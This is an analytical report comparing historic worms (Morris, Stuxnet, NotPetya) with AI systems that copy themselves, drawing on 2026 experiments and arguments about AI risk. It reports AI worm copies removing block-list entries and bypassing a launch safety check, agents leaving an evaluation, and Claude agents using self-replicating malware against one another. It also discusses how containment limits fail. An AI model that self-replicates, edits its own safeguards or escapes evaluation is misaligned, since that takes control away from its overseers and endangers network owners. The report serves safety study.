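We can test the second premise by keeping Morris's wishes the same and changing something else. In the growth model used earlier, immortal copies would have stopped multiplying if Morris had made them about 120 times rarer. On a network of four machines, the original worm might have stabilized on its own. Morris would have wanted the same thing in every case, so his wishes cannot explain why the worm caused an outage.

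Kelty (2010), in *The Morris Worm*, writes that security researchers take the risk from a worm to be the risk to one computer multiplied by the number of computers affected. If *N* is the number of infected computers and *h* is the average harm to each, the total harm is

*H* = *N* × *h*

The number of computers a faulty program affects, *N*, usually depends on how many people install it. A worm increases *N* by copying itself, so it can cause a lot of harm even if its maker intended the harm per computer, *h*, to be tiny. Wide spread alone is not enough to cause a lot of harm, though. Stuxnet reached a very large number of computers, but *h* was small on almost all of them because its payload did not run.

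Kelty concludes that worms pose no "systemic" risk, meaning a new risk beyond the sum of the risks to individual machines. The 1988 outage does not fit this conclusion well. Uninfected computers lost service when people disconnected them, and infected ones slowed down as their neighbours sent them more copies of the worm. In such cases the harm per infected machine (*h*) rises with the number of infected machines (*N*), so the total harm can grow faster than *N*.

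### The people behind the programs

One could object that people planned both worms. Morris tested his attack for two weeks before releasing it, and Stuxnet's makers spent years on theirs. Boudry makes a similar point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* about AI that people select for addictiveness or for use in attacks. He says that the harm from such AI still comes from human intentions, and compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. On this view, the worms are evidence about careless or hostile people, and are misleading examples of harm without intent.

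The objection is right that people intended the releases, but someone can intend a release without intending its size. A camper who lights a fire in a dry forest may burn the forest down without meaning to. The Second Circuit made the same distinction when it upheld Morris's conviction without requiring proof that he intended the damage.

The comparison with cigarettes also fails for Morris. A tobacco company earns more from every additional smoker, so it has a reason to spread its harmful product. Morris gained nothing from a second copy of his worm on a machine, and extra copies led people to discover the worm.

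Still, neither worm is an example of harm without human fault, since neither outbreak would have happened if somebody had decided not to release the program. But the argument is about whether AI needs a mind to cause a catastrophe, and a careless person with a mindless replicator could be enough. *TASRA* (2023), which Andrew Critch wrote with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, sorts large-scale harms from AI by whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Every category involves people, including the categories for harm that nobody wanted.

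### NotPetya and the question of scale

Neither the Morris worm nor Stuxnet caused a catastrophe. The Morris worm disrupted a few thousand machines for a few days, and nobody has confirmed that Stuxnet damaged equipment outside one plant. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that struck Ukraine on 27 June 2017, is a better candidate for a catastrophe.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, NotPetya got in through a back door in MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom, but they had no way to pay and recover their data. CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case study from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, concludes that the ransom was most likely a cover for an attempt to damage Ukraine's economy. By 4 July the attackers had collected only about $10,000. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military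 operation* (2018) reports that the British and American governments blamed the Russian military.

The damage was far greater than in 1988. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and ports closed around the world. The drug company Merck lost $300 million in one quarter and expected to lose about as much in the next. It also had to stop production and borrow vaccines from the US emergency stockpile. Estimates of the total vary widely:

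| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion and rising | Companies that had reported losses | The security company Cybereason, in Council on Foreign Relations |
| Over $10 billion | Worldwide losses | CCDCOE |

The lower figure is certainly incomplete, and the Council on Foreign Relations thought the real cost was probably much higher, especially in countries near Russia. Axios cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. If the $1.2 billion covered all losses outside Ukraine, and those were a fifth of the total, the total would be $6 billion. This is rough, because many companies never reported their losses and some that did may have been Ukrainian, but a total of several billion dollars seems realistic.

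Even $10 billion was only about one eight-thousandth of the world's economic output that year. NotPetya also took Chernobyl's radiation monitoring system offline, so a similar program could plausibly endanger lives. But the known losses were mostly commercial and were not a catastrophe by the definition used here.

How far NotPetya's makers meant it to spread is disputed. According to CCDCOE, they apparently wanted it to stay inside the networks of the organisations it infected, probably to keep it closer to its targets. But international companies with offices in Ukraine had networks that crossed borders, and the program spread through them to other countries. If CCDCOE is right, the limit worked as written but was a poor way to confine the program to one country. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" in a statement quoted in *White House pins ‘reckless’ cyberattack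 on Russia* (Sobczak, 2018).

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a program can be confined to internal networks and still damage every company it reaches. It is unclear whether the makers foresaw the foreign victims. They had chosen accounting software used by companies in Ukraine, and they could easily have guessed that some of those companies would have foreign owners. The spread abroad was a reckless release if they guessed this and went ahead, and an escape if they never considered it.

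NotPetya only partly supports the third premise. It showed that a self-copying program could cause billions of dollars of damage, some of it perhaps beyond what its makers wanted. But they intended *h* to be large, since they wrote the program to destroy data, and most of the victims were in the country they meant to hurt. If 80 per cent of a $10 billion loss was in Ukraine, at most about $2 billion fell elsewhere. That is still hundreds of times the likely cost of the 1988 outage, but it came from a weapon that hit too many people, not from a harmless program that became harmful by multiplying.

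### Outbreaks that people could end

People also stopped these programs. All copies of the 1988 Morris worm worked the same way, so a repair that kept out one copy kept out the rest. Stuxnet changed only when its makers wrote new versions. Boudry calls computer viruses the closest existing analogue to AI that reproduces without human control. He points out that attackers and defenders have competed for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, because defenders have always caught up long before a virus infected every computer.

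That record is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a small risk. If the chance of a worm causing a catastrophe had been 2 per cent each year since 1988, the chance of getting through the 38 years to 2026 without one would still have been about 46 per cent. Most of the programs in that record also had little ability to adapt. As Boudry notes, some viruses alter their own code to evade antivirus software, but their makers designed them to do so.

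Adaptation could let a worm survive a patch that would otherwise end the outbreak. Suppose that 6,000 copies of a worm are running when people install a patch that lowers its reproduction number to 0.5. The existing copies cause 3,000 new infections, those cause 1,500, and so on, so the outbreak dies out after about 6,000 more infections. Now suppose that one new copy in a thousand has a change that defeats the patch and passes to its own copies. About six such copies would appear before the outbreak ended, and any of them could start it again. If the rate were one in a million, the chance of even one appearing would be only about 0.6 per cent.

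The rate was effectively zero for the worms in this report. Random errors usually break an ordinary program, as probably happened to the corrupted copy that Shoch and Hupp blamed for the crashes at PARC.

Adaptation does not require a mind. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the drugs kill the susceptible ones and leave the rest to reproduce. Boudry quotes a warning by Müller and his co-authors that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI would favour the systems best able to evade control. He agrees that such systems would probably be very hard to eliminate completely, but expects an arms race that neither side wins for good.

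The best evidence that mindless replicators can cause a catastrophe is biological. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. Long before that, microbes called cyanobacteria transformed the planet by releasing oxygen into the air.

But these examples do not transfer easily to software. People can switch off a computer and reinstall its programs, which they cannot do with a human body. A biological virus also has a long history of selection behind it. Boudry points out that the ancestors of the virus that caused COVID-19 had evolved in animals for hundreds of millions of years. A program would most likely have to do its worst harm indirectly, by disabling things that people need to stay alive, such as power or medical supplies.

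Boudry also takes comfort in how rarely parasites drive their hosts to extinction. That is a good reason to doubt that a replicator would kill everyone, but smallpox was a catastrophe without coming close to causing human extinction. The third premise is therefore plausible by analogy with disease, but no computer worm has yet shown it to be true.

### Catastrophe through selection or interaction

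Some writers on AI argue that a catastrophe could happen without any system or person intending it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues this from evolution. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions, even if people do the copying.

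Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents different rules. Some agents must never break the law, while others only have to avoid getting caught. The second group has more options, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. Nobody has to want lawless AI for it to become common. Hendrycks compares such systems to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no bad intentions, but flukes that behave like this leave more offspring.

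The Morris worm did not meet all of Hendrycks's conditions for natural selection. Its copies varied, since some became immortal and others did not, and the immortal ones lasted longer. But each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of becoming immortal, whether or not its parent was. Because immortality was not inherited, selection could not make it more common from one generation to the next.

Hendrycks's argument also differs from the argument about worms because the AI agents he fears can deceive people and seek power. He writes that evolution becomes worrying when it acts on agents that can behave flexibly. He argues that dangerous goals could emerge without anyone designing them, which could be true even if a catastrophe requires goals.

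Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich replied to him in *The Selfish Machine*. They compare current AI to domesticated animals and argue that selection can favour obedience, even in a ruthless market, as long as people decide which systems to copy. But they agree that superintelligent AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Müller and colleagues also think it would be dangerous for people to lose control of AI's reproduction, but they are less confident that domestication keeps AI safe, because people can only judge complex systems by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

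*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls AI "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. The definition does not mention motives, so a mindless replicator could in principle qualify. The Morris worm met neither condition, because it changed very little and people removed most of it within three days.

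*TASRA* also describes harm from unexpected interactions between many AI systems, none of which has to be dangerous by itself. The machines at MIT's Statistics Center are a small example. They kept the infection going by reinfecting each other, though no copy of the worm had a plan to survive.

### Catastrophe through planning

Other arguments about AI risk do depend on goals. In the best known, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. According to Heylighen, Bostrom's argument rests on two claims. The first is that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so even a superintelligent AI might aim only to make paperclips. The second is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and removing obstacles, are useful for almost any goal. The AI would therefore have a reason to stop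 people from interfering, and might also use them as material for paperclips.

Bostrom's paperclip AI does not intend to hurt anyone. It harms people as a side effect of pursuing its goal, much as the Morris worm crashed computers in 1988 as a side effect of copying itself. On both Bostrom's view and the argument from worms, a catastrophe does not require malice, but the two differ on whether it requires planning.

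*Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, belongs to the same tradition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on it to argue that AI systems able to pursue goals competently may seek power as a means to those goals. The damage they could do would depend on how much power they gained. They would not need to enjoy power or value it for itself. A system whose only goal was survival, and which could not count on anyone else to protect it, might still have good reason to seek power.

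Heylighen rejects Bostrom's scenario. He argues that nothing could compute every possible obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots, and then work out how to remove them all. In his view, useful AI has to ignore most possibilities, and language models do this by relying on values absorbed from human writing, so they would never consider using people as raw material.

This is a good argument against the possibility of a perfect planner, but an AI could be dangerous without being one. People cannot list every obstacle either, and some people have still planned their way to enormous power. Heylighen also assumes that the values a model has absorbed will keep guiding it, but much of the dispute is about whether they will.

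Heylighen thinks AI could be dangerous for a different reason. If AI agents could replicate and vary, selection might favour those that made the most copies. They could become parasites like computer viruses but much more adaptable, and might compete with people for electricity. So even someone who finds the paperclip story absurd can take the danger of replicating AI seriously. Heylighen therefore advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that can.

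### Possibility and likelihood

The four premises do not quite prove the conclusion. Some mindless replicators might be catastrophic, and some AI systems might be mindless replicators, but it does not follow that any AI system might be a catastrophic one. The argument also needs a single system that could spread widely, do serious harm and survive attempts to remove it, all without planning. Some biological viruses have done all three, so the combination is possible in principle. If software could do the same, serious AI risk need not depend on goals.

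The argument from the worms is very little help in estimating how likely such a catastrophe is. That would depend on how often people release replicating AI, how often it spreads out of control, and how often the result is catastrophic. If the chances were one in ten at each step, the overall chance would be one in a thousand, and if they were one in a hundred, it would be one in a million. We can't tell from the two worms which is closer, and they are also a poor sample, because people remember them for spreading so far.

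The argument also does not show that goals make no difference. If a mindless AI replicator had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and one that could plan had a one in ten chance, the risk would be serious even without goals, but a hundred times greater with them. A replicator that could plan might increase each of the quantities discussed above. It could look for new ways into computers when people closed the old ones, attack the machines whose failure would do the most harm, and hide copies before anyone began to remove them. Morris's worm, by contrast, kept trying the same few methods on whatever machines it found.

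## AI systems that copy themselves: how far the comparison with worms holds

The Morris worm kept trying the few methods that Morris had written in advance. In 2026 several groups tested programs that use a language model to work out what to do on each new machine. Their experiments are the best evidence so far on whether AI systems could be replicators. They also show what can happen to limits like those built into the Morris worm and Stuxnet when the copies can change them.

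### What gets copied

People use "AI replication" for at least three things, which differ in what passes from one computer to the next.

The smallest of these replicators is a piece of text. An AI assistant that handles email may follow instructions it finds in a message. If those include copying the text into outgoing mail, the text will reach other people's assistants. *AI Worms and Self-Propagating LLM Malware 2026* (2026), a blog post, credits researchers from Cornell Tech, the Technion and Intuit with the first demonstration, in March 2024. They named it Morris II, after the 1988 worm. A later example, ClawWorm, dates from March 2026. The assistants copy the text much as a cell copies a virus, so Eichin and Rochlis could reasonably have called these texts viruses.

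An AI-directed worm breaks into computers and copies itself, as older worms did, but uses a language model to choose its actions. The model can run on a different machine.

A model can also copy its own weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. Anyone with the weights can run the model without its developer's help. But the copy needs a computer powerful enough to run it, and it is a replicator only if it can make further copies.

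*personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that OpenClaw and similar AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) are defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy those files to another computer without copying the model's weights. It would be far easier to move than a model, but it would still depend on a model run by somebody else, who could cut it off.

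### A worm directed by a language model

The most detailed test of an AI-directed worm is in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (June 2026). They used an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, without training it further. It was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The machines ran various versions of Linux and Windows, and some imitated devices such as cameras and printers. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others, and nobody guided it after that.

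On average, the worm correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 (70 per cent of the network) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62 per cent). The paper gives 73.8 per cent for gaining administrator rights because it counts only the machines where the worm had found the weakness. The copies formed chains of up to seven generations.

The researchers counted a machine as soon as a copy of the worm started running on it, even if something later killed that copy, so these figures do not show how many machines stayed infected for long.

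In 954 attempts, the worm identified the right weakness 785 times, broke in 346 times and started a copy 306 times, so about one attempt in three produced a copy. The worm still reached most of the network because its copies kept retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed.

Once the worm had broken in, it copied itself 88 per cent of the time, in large part because of tools the researchers had written. The model often made errors when it had to install the worm by itself, so the tools packed up the program, installed what it needed and started it. The model mainly had to handle machines on which these tools failed. People had written most of the copying procedure in advance, as Morris did, and only the worm's way of breaking in was really new.

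The worm could also use flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. On three machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The researchers had supplied public documents about the flaws, so the result shows that the model could apply new information but not that it could discover flaws itself. Even so, this ability weakens a defence that worked in 1988, when closing a few known entry points was enough to end the outbreak.

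In the 15 long runs, the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test networks, because Guan and colleagues had too few GPUs to run it on captured machines. They separately tested whether the worm could set up the model on machines with GPUs once it had been given administrator access. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

In the long runs, every request to the model went back through the chain of parent copies to the first machine, and from there to the pool. Disconnecting the first machine would therefore have left all the copies without a model, although the paper says that the worm has no single point of failure. A worm that had set up the model on several captured machines would not have this weakness, but the long runs did not test such a worm.

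The network was also easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Many machines on a real network would have no weakness the worm could use, so the shares above are weak evidence of how far it would spread there. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a hostile maker would probably add one.

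### Models that copy their own weights

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether an AI model can obtain money and computers, get hold of a model's weights, install them elsewhere and keep the copy running. They tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the separate steps.

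By May 2026 some AI models could, in a test, break into a new machine, install a set of weights there and start a copy that could do the same. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on a network with vulnerable web applications. An open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts. A Qwen model from an earlier series succeeded in only 6 to 19 per cent, although it was more than four times as large, so size alone is a poor guide to this ability.

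The highest figure, 81 per cent, is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but Euronews (2026) also reported that the commercial models were installing Qwen's files rather than their own. Each copy Opus made was therefore a Qwen model, and later generations would depend on how well Qwen could copy itself. At Qwen's rate of 33 per cent, three further generations in a row would succeed less than 4 per cent of the time if each copy had one attempt.

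A copy that can keep trying is a different matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each copy makes *m* attempts, the reproduction number is

*R* = *mp*

If each attempt at copying succeeds with probability *p* = 0.33, then *R*, the average number of new copies each copy makes, exceeds one once copies average slightly more than three attempts each. A low success rate therefore slows a replicator but contains it only if something also limits the number of attempts.

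The relevance of these results to real networks is disputed. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research ran the tests, warned that people would soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI that could copy itself to thousands of computers. In the same article, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results less frightening. O'Reilly's point seems right for well-run companies, but many networks are not closely monitored, and Stuxnet circulated for about a year before a security company identified it.

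### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether a replicator needs powerful computers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* considers household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, which are cheap, numerous and often badly secured.

To test whether everyday devices could run a useful model, researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. The split model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. In another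 test, a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

The researchers also placed a worm on one of eight simulated Android devices and told it to spread to the rest and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

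Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. They expected such a worm to spread slowly, taking days to double, but to be hard to remove because it could not be switched off from one central place. The report also predicted a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control. Landymore (2026) quotes this passage in *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices*.

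Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux project, rejected the warning. As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had been explicitly told to spread, and that the target devices required no login. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline suggested. Bonifacic (2026) made a milder criticism in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, arguing that the threat is less novel than it seems.

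Kurtzer's most serious objection is the missing login, since breaking in is a large part of what a worm has to do. Anthropic's researchers accepted the point. Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they called the results an upper bound for this reason. The orders to spread matter less, because Morris's worm also spread only because he had written it to, and anyone who released an AI worm could give it the same order.

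The tests by Air and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues did include breaking in, though only to machines with known weaknesses. Between them, the three groups have shown most of the steps an AI replicator would need, but the small models failed at combining the steps. Nobody has yet shown a small model completing all of them on ordinary household devices, and a forecast based on past improvement cannot establish whether one will.

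### What became of the old limits

The limits on Morris's worm and Stuxnet have rough counterparts in the worm that Guan and colleagues built.

| | Morris worm | Stuxnet (1.x) | Guan and colleagues' worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate copies | New copy checked after it arrived | Check for an existing infection | Copy reserved a target before attacking it |
| Duration | No stop date | No new infections after 24 June 2012 | None described; each run lasted seven days |
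| Permitted hosts | Any it could enter | Broad for spread, one type of plant for the payload | Any not on a block list, if the copy passed a launch check |
| Computing power needed | Little | Little | One large GPU, which many copies could share |
| Changes to its own code | None | Only updates from the makers | Copies sometimes edited it |

The newer worm's duplicate check avoided several of Morris's mistakes. Each copy skipped machines that already had the worm and reserved a machine before attacking it, so two copies did not work on the same target. Unlike copies of the Morris worm, new copies also received their parent's information about which targets remained.

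The maker of an AI-directed worm also has a stronger reason than Morris did to get this check right. Morris lost nothing directly when his worm made a duplicate, but each attack by an AI-directed worm takes hundreds of requests to the model, which a duplicate would waste. An accidental overload like the one in 1988 is therefore less likely with this kind of worm. But the check depends on messages between copies, and a break in the network could defeat it in the way that Shoch and Hupp described at Xerox PARC.

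The AI systems in the paper have no stop date like Stuxnet's. Adding one would be simple, since a copy would need only a clock to check the date, but the stop date would have to remain in place when copies change their own code.

The block list and the launch check are the closest equivalents to Stuxnet's target match. The target match determined where the payload would act, whereas the block list named machines that the worm had to leave alone, such as those the researchers used for monitoring. The launch check required each new copy to confirm that it was inside a virtual machine and then obtain a permit from a server that the worm did not control. The server refused permits if any of the surrounding safety controls had failed.

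A permit server comes closer to a total limit than anything in the Morris worm or Stuxnet because it can stop new copies everywhere at once, though not copies already running. The researchers intended it only to prevent accidents, such as someone starting the worm on a laptop, and pointed out that a malicious person could delete the check.

### Computing power as a limit on spread

The Morris worm could run on thousands of ordinary machines and slowed down only after overloading them. A worm that depends on a language model is short of computing power from the start. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert doubted that the most powerful models could replicate at all with present resources, and others thought that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention.

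Smaller models are easier to move. One with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and copying it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 72 minutes. That is slow for a worm but short compared with the time the model needs to break into the next machine. Running the model is probably a tighter constraint than copying it.

Guan and colleagues' worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first, instead of exponentially, and took about five days to reach half the network. The shared pool of computing power probably explains much of that. It could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, however many copies there were, so new copies divided the pool without adding to it.

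If captured machines supplied the computing power, growth could become exponential again. Suppose that one GPU supports *b* new infections a day, that a share *q* of infected machines have a suitable GPU, and that the worm sets up the model on a share *s* of those. The number of infected machines, *N*, then grows at a rate of

d*N*/d*t* = *bqsN*

and doubles every (ln 2)/(*bqs*) days.

The experiment gives rough values for all three. Ten simultaneous requests produced about 16 infections in five days, and one of the newer GPUs in the pool could serve about six requests, so *b* is about 2. Five of the 33 machines represented hosts with GPUs, so *q* is 0.15, and 22 successes in 32 attempts make *s* about 0.69. With these values, the worm would double roughly every 3.3 days. If only one machine in a hundred had a suitable GPU, doubling would take about 50 days.

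This assumes the pool was fully busy and the worm never ran short of vulnerable machines. If the pool had spare capacity, each GPU could support more infections and growth would be faster, while growth would be slower on a better-defended network. But the comparison with 1988 hardly depends on these details, since the load on the Utah machine doubled about every 24 minutes.

The television boxes would be slow too. At 0.39 tokens a second, 15 boxes together produce about 34,000 tokens a day. If taking over one device required 300 replies of 500 tokens each, they would need about four and a half days. The group would also be fragile, because each box held a piece of the model. Unplugging one would presumably stop them all, unless another device held the same piece. The PARC worms, which also spread a computation over several machines, could replace a missing segment.

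Slow growth gives people more time, but it does not contain a worm. At three days per doubling, one infection would become 100,000 in about 50 days. A slow worm might also go unnoticed for longer, since the sudden load exposed Morris's. The owner of an expensive GPU would probably notice something else using it, but the owner of a television box might just think it had become slow.

### Copies that change their own code

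Guan and colleagues' worm modified itself on several occasions, though they had not instructed it to. The block list was a file in the worm's own code, and the worm checked it whenever it chose a new target. Some copies found the file and removed the address of the machine they were about to attack.

Something similar happened with the launch check. On two types of operating system, it wrongly stopped new copies because it failed to recognise that they were inside a virtual machine. On several occasions the parent copy received the error and bypassed the check. Somebody repairing the program might have done much the same. But the worm had no reliable way to tell a faulty safety check from a working one, and the block list was not faulty.

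Nothing got out of the test network because the essential controls ran on the computers hosting the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. The researchers designed the experiment on the principle that limits stored on a machine cannot be relied on to contain a program that can take full control of it.

The worm's task was to take over a machine, and the block list prevented that, so these edits do not require a wish to escape. A model that is good at removing obstacles will sometimes remove a safeguard unless something makes it treat safeguards differently.

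No copy of the Morris worm could have edited its own code, and its immortal copies did not pass on their immortality. But an AI system that edits its own program would presumably pass on the changed version when it copies itself. The paper does not report whether this happened, but if it did, a limit that one copy removed would stay removed in all its descendants.

Selection could then make copies that have lost a limit more common. Suppose 1 per cent of copies have lost a limit and make three new copies each per generation, while restricted copies make two. After ten generations, the unrestricted copies would make up about 37 per cent of the newest generation. The runs on the test network lasted no more than seven generations and had only 33 machines to fill, so they could hardly have shown such an effect.

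Unlike copies of the Morris worm, copies of an AI system can also pass on what they have learned without changing any code. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's tests, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and the success rate for setting up the model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

A model's weights are harder to change usefully. Copying a model normally reproduces them exactly, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that perfect copies do not evolve. To study imperfect copying, its experiment uses a tiny model of 10,761 weights and a copying program that introduces mutations.

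A large model may not have to rely on random changes. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and became more accurate on new problems. It also found and repaired a fault that the researchers had put into a copy of it. Three smaller models from the same family, with two, four and nine billion parameters, could not repair their damaged copies. The experiment tested self-modification, not spreading between computers, but it makes the comparison with ordinary programs less reassuring, because a model that tests its changes could discard the harmful ones before copying itself.

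### Limits in words and limits in code

Morris and the makers of Stuxnet had to write the limits on their worms in code. The maker of an AI replicator could also write limits in ordinary language, for example by telling it to stay on one company's network. Such an instruction could be weaker than a limit in code, depending on what goes wrong.

An instruction is less reliable when a small model has to follow it. Saxton gave a model with one billion parameters a list of three household devices it was allowed to control. The model followed his three rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One informal trial proves little, but a few lines of code checking each command against the list would have blocked that command every time.

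Guan and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. Small models often attempted steps in the wrong order or repeated attacks that had already failed, so the researchers wrote code that made the worm finish each stage before starting the next and abandon an approach after repeated failures. They relied on code rather than instructions to make the worm effective, and the same reasoning favors using code to keep it safe.

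Small failure rates also add up over many decisions. If a model ignored an instruction once in 1,000 decisions and made 300 decisions for each machine, it would break the instruction at least once on about a quarter of the machines.

But the block list was in code, and the worm rewrote it. A limit in code is stronger than an instruction only if the copy cannot edit the code or run without it. If it can do either, the limit also depends on whether the model leaves it in place, and a clear instruction not to change the block list might protect the list better than putting it in code does. Guan and colleagues did not test this.

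One advantage of instructions is that they can cover situations their author did not foresee. Morris's check dealt with only one cause of overload. A capable model told not to slow down its host could have measured the load and quit, whatever the cause. That would still have been a local limit, so it would not have limited the total number of machines infected.

A system can also exceed its intended scope without copying itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond their limits in pursuit of a task and left the evaluation in which they were being tested, as the independent evaluator METR reported in August.

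An agent may create a replicator to accomplish some other task. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had three copies of a Claude model work on the same software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic had not asked for a replicator, so it had not decided how far one should spread.

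## Limits that hold after release, and why makers weaken them

Even a maker who has decided how far a replicator should spread may have a reason to weaken its limits. If a copy stops when it receives a certain signal, anyone who can imitate the signal can stop it. A maker who expects opposition will want some copies to keep running despite the signal, but those copies will also keep running when the signal is genuine.

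### The price of surviving a false "yes"

Morris faced this conflict when he wrote his one-in-seven rule, which the Second Circuit attributed to his fear of false "yes" replies. Spafford also thought the rule might be a defence against a fake worm on the port where copies listened for each other. Other parts of the code fit this explanation. Eichin and Rochlis found that a new copy rejected a wrong identification number and kept running. A listening copy also ignored requests from other machines, so nobody could have used the check to shut down copies across the network.

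His fear was reasonable because the identification numbers were in the program, so anyone who took it apart could have built a fake listener. A real listener sent its random number without waiting for the newcomer's, but a fake one could have waited and then chosen a number that made the sum even. Every newcomer that ran the check would then have had to quit.

The copies that skipped the check would have survived this defence, but only at a rate that also guaranteed an overload. Suppose that each copy places *a* new copies an hour, that a share *s* of them skip the check, and that shutdowns remove each copy at an average rate of *m* an hour. The number of check-skipping copies, *N*, then grows at a rate of

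d*N*/d*t* = (*sa* − *m*)*N*

This holds whether the machines have real listeners or fake ones, because a copy that skips the check is unaffected by either. If *sa* is greater than *m*, the worm survives even if every machine has a fake listener, but copies also pile up on unprotected machines. If *sa* is smaller than *m*, the pile-up stops, but fake listeners on every machine would kill the worm. At the rates used earlier, the dividing line is a ratio of one in 840, and no ratio above or below it would have given Morris a worm that could survive fake listeners everywhere without piling up on unprotected machines.

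The conflict is this severe only if nearly every machine has a fake listener. If only some did, ordinary copies would have survived on the other machines, and Morris would not have needed the exemption.

People found instead that they could keep the worm out by creating a directory called "sh". The worm's installation commands gave the new program that name, or an alternative if a file called "sh" was in the way. According to Spafford, staff at Purdue confirmed on the evening of 3 November that the directory worked, presumably because the commands checked only for ordinary files. This also stopped copies that would have been immortal, since they never started.

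Stuxnet's makers could not require each copy to get permission from a server, because the worm would then have stopped before reaching the isolated computers it had to infect. Instead, they gave it more ways to spread. Symantec found an uninstall routine in the worm, so the makers could perhaps have ordered copies on connected computers to remove themselves, at least until Iran blocked the control servers.

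### How different limits fail

Any limit will fail on some machines, because clocks are wrong, messages get lost and programs crash. Limits differ in what the copies do when the limit fails, and in who besides the maker can use the limit to stop them.

| Limit | When something goes wrong | Who could use it to stop copies early |
|---|---|---|
| Check that continues after an error | Surplus copies keep running | Someone who can fake a valid answer |
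| Check that quits after an error | Some wanted copies disappear | Anyone who can cause errors |
| Fixed stop date | Copies with wrong clocks stop early or late | Each machine's owner, by changing the clock |
| Permission that copies must renew | Copies stop | The maker, or anyone who can block the renewal |
| Stop signal from outside | Copies that miss the signal keep running | The maker, or anyone who can imitate the signal |
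| Cap that relies on counting copies | Lost messages can lead to extra copies | Anyone who can inflate the count |

Quitting after an error can kill a useful program. Some of Shoch and Hupp's worms replaced lost segments too slowly and "just withered and died". Others were what they called high strung, and a single lost message could make them abandon a healthy segment and look for a new one. A fast-spreading worm can survive far more copies quitting by mistake. If each copy would otherwise cause ten new infections, nine out of ten new copies could quit by mistake and the worm would still maintain its numbers. Morris could probably have made his worm quit after every error and still reached most of the network.

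A stop date works without any communication with the released program, but the maker must choose it before knowing what will go wrong. A one-week limit on the Morris worm would have taken effect several days too late to prevent the outage.

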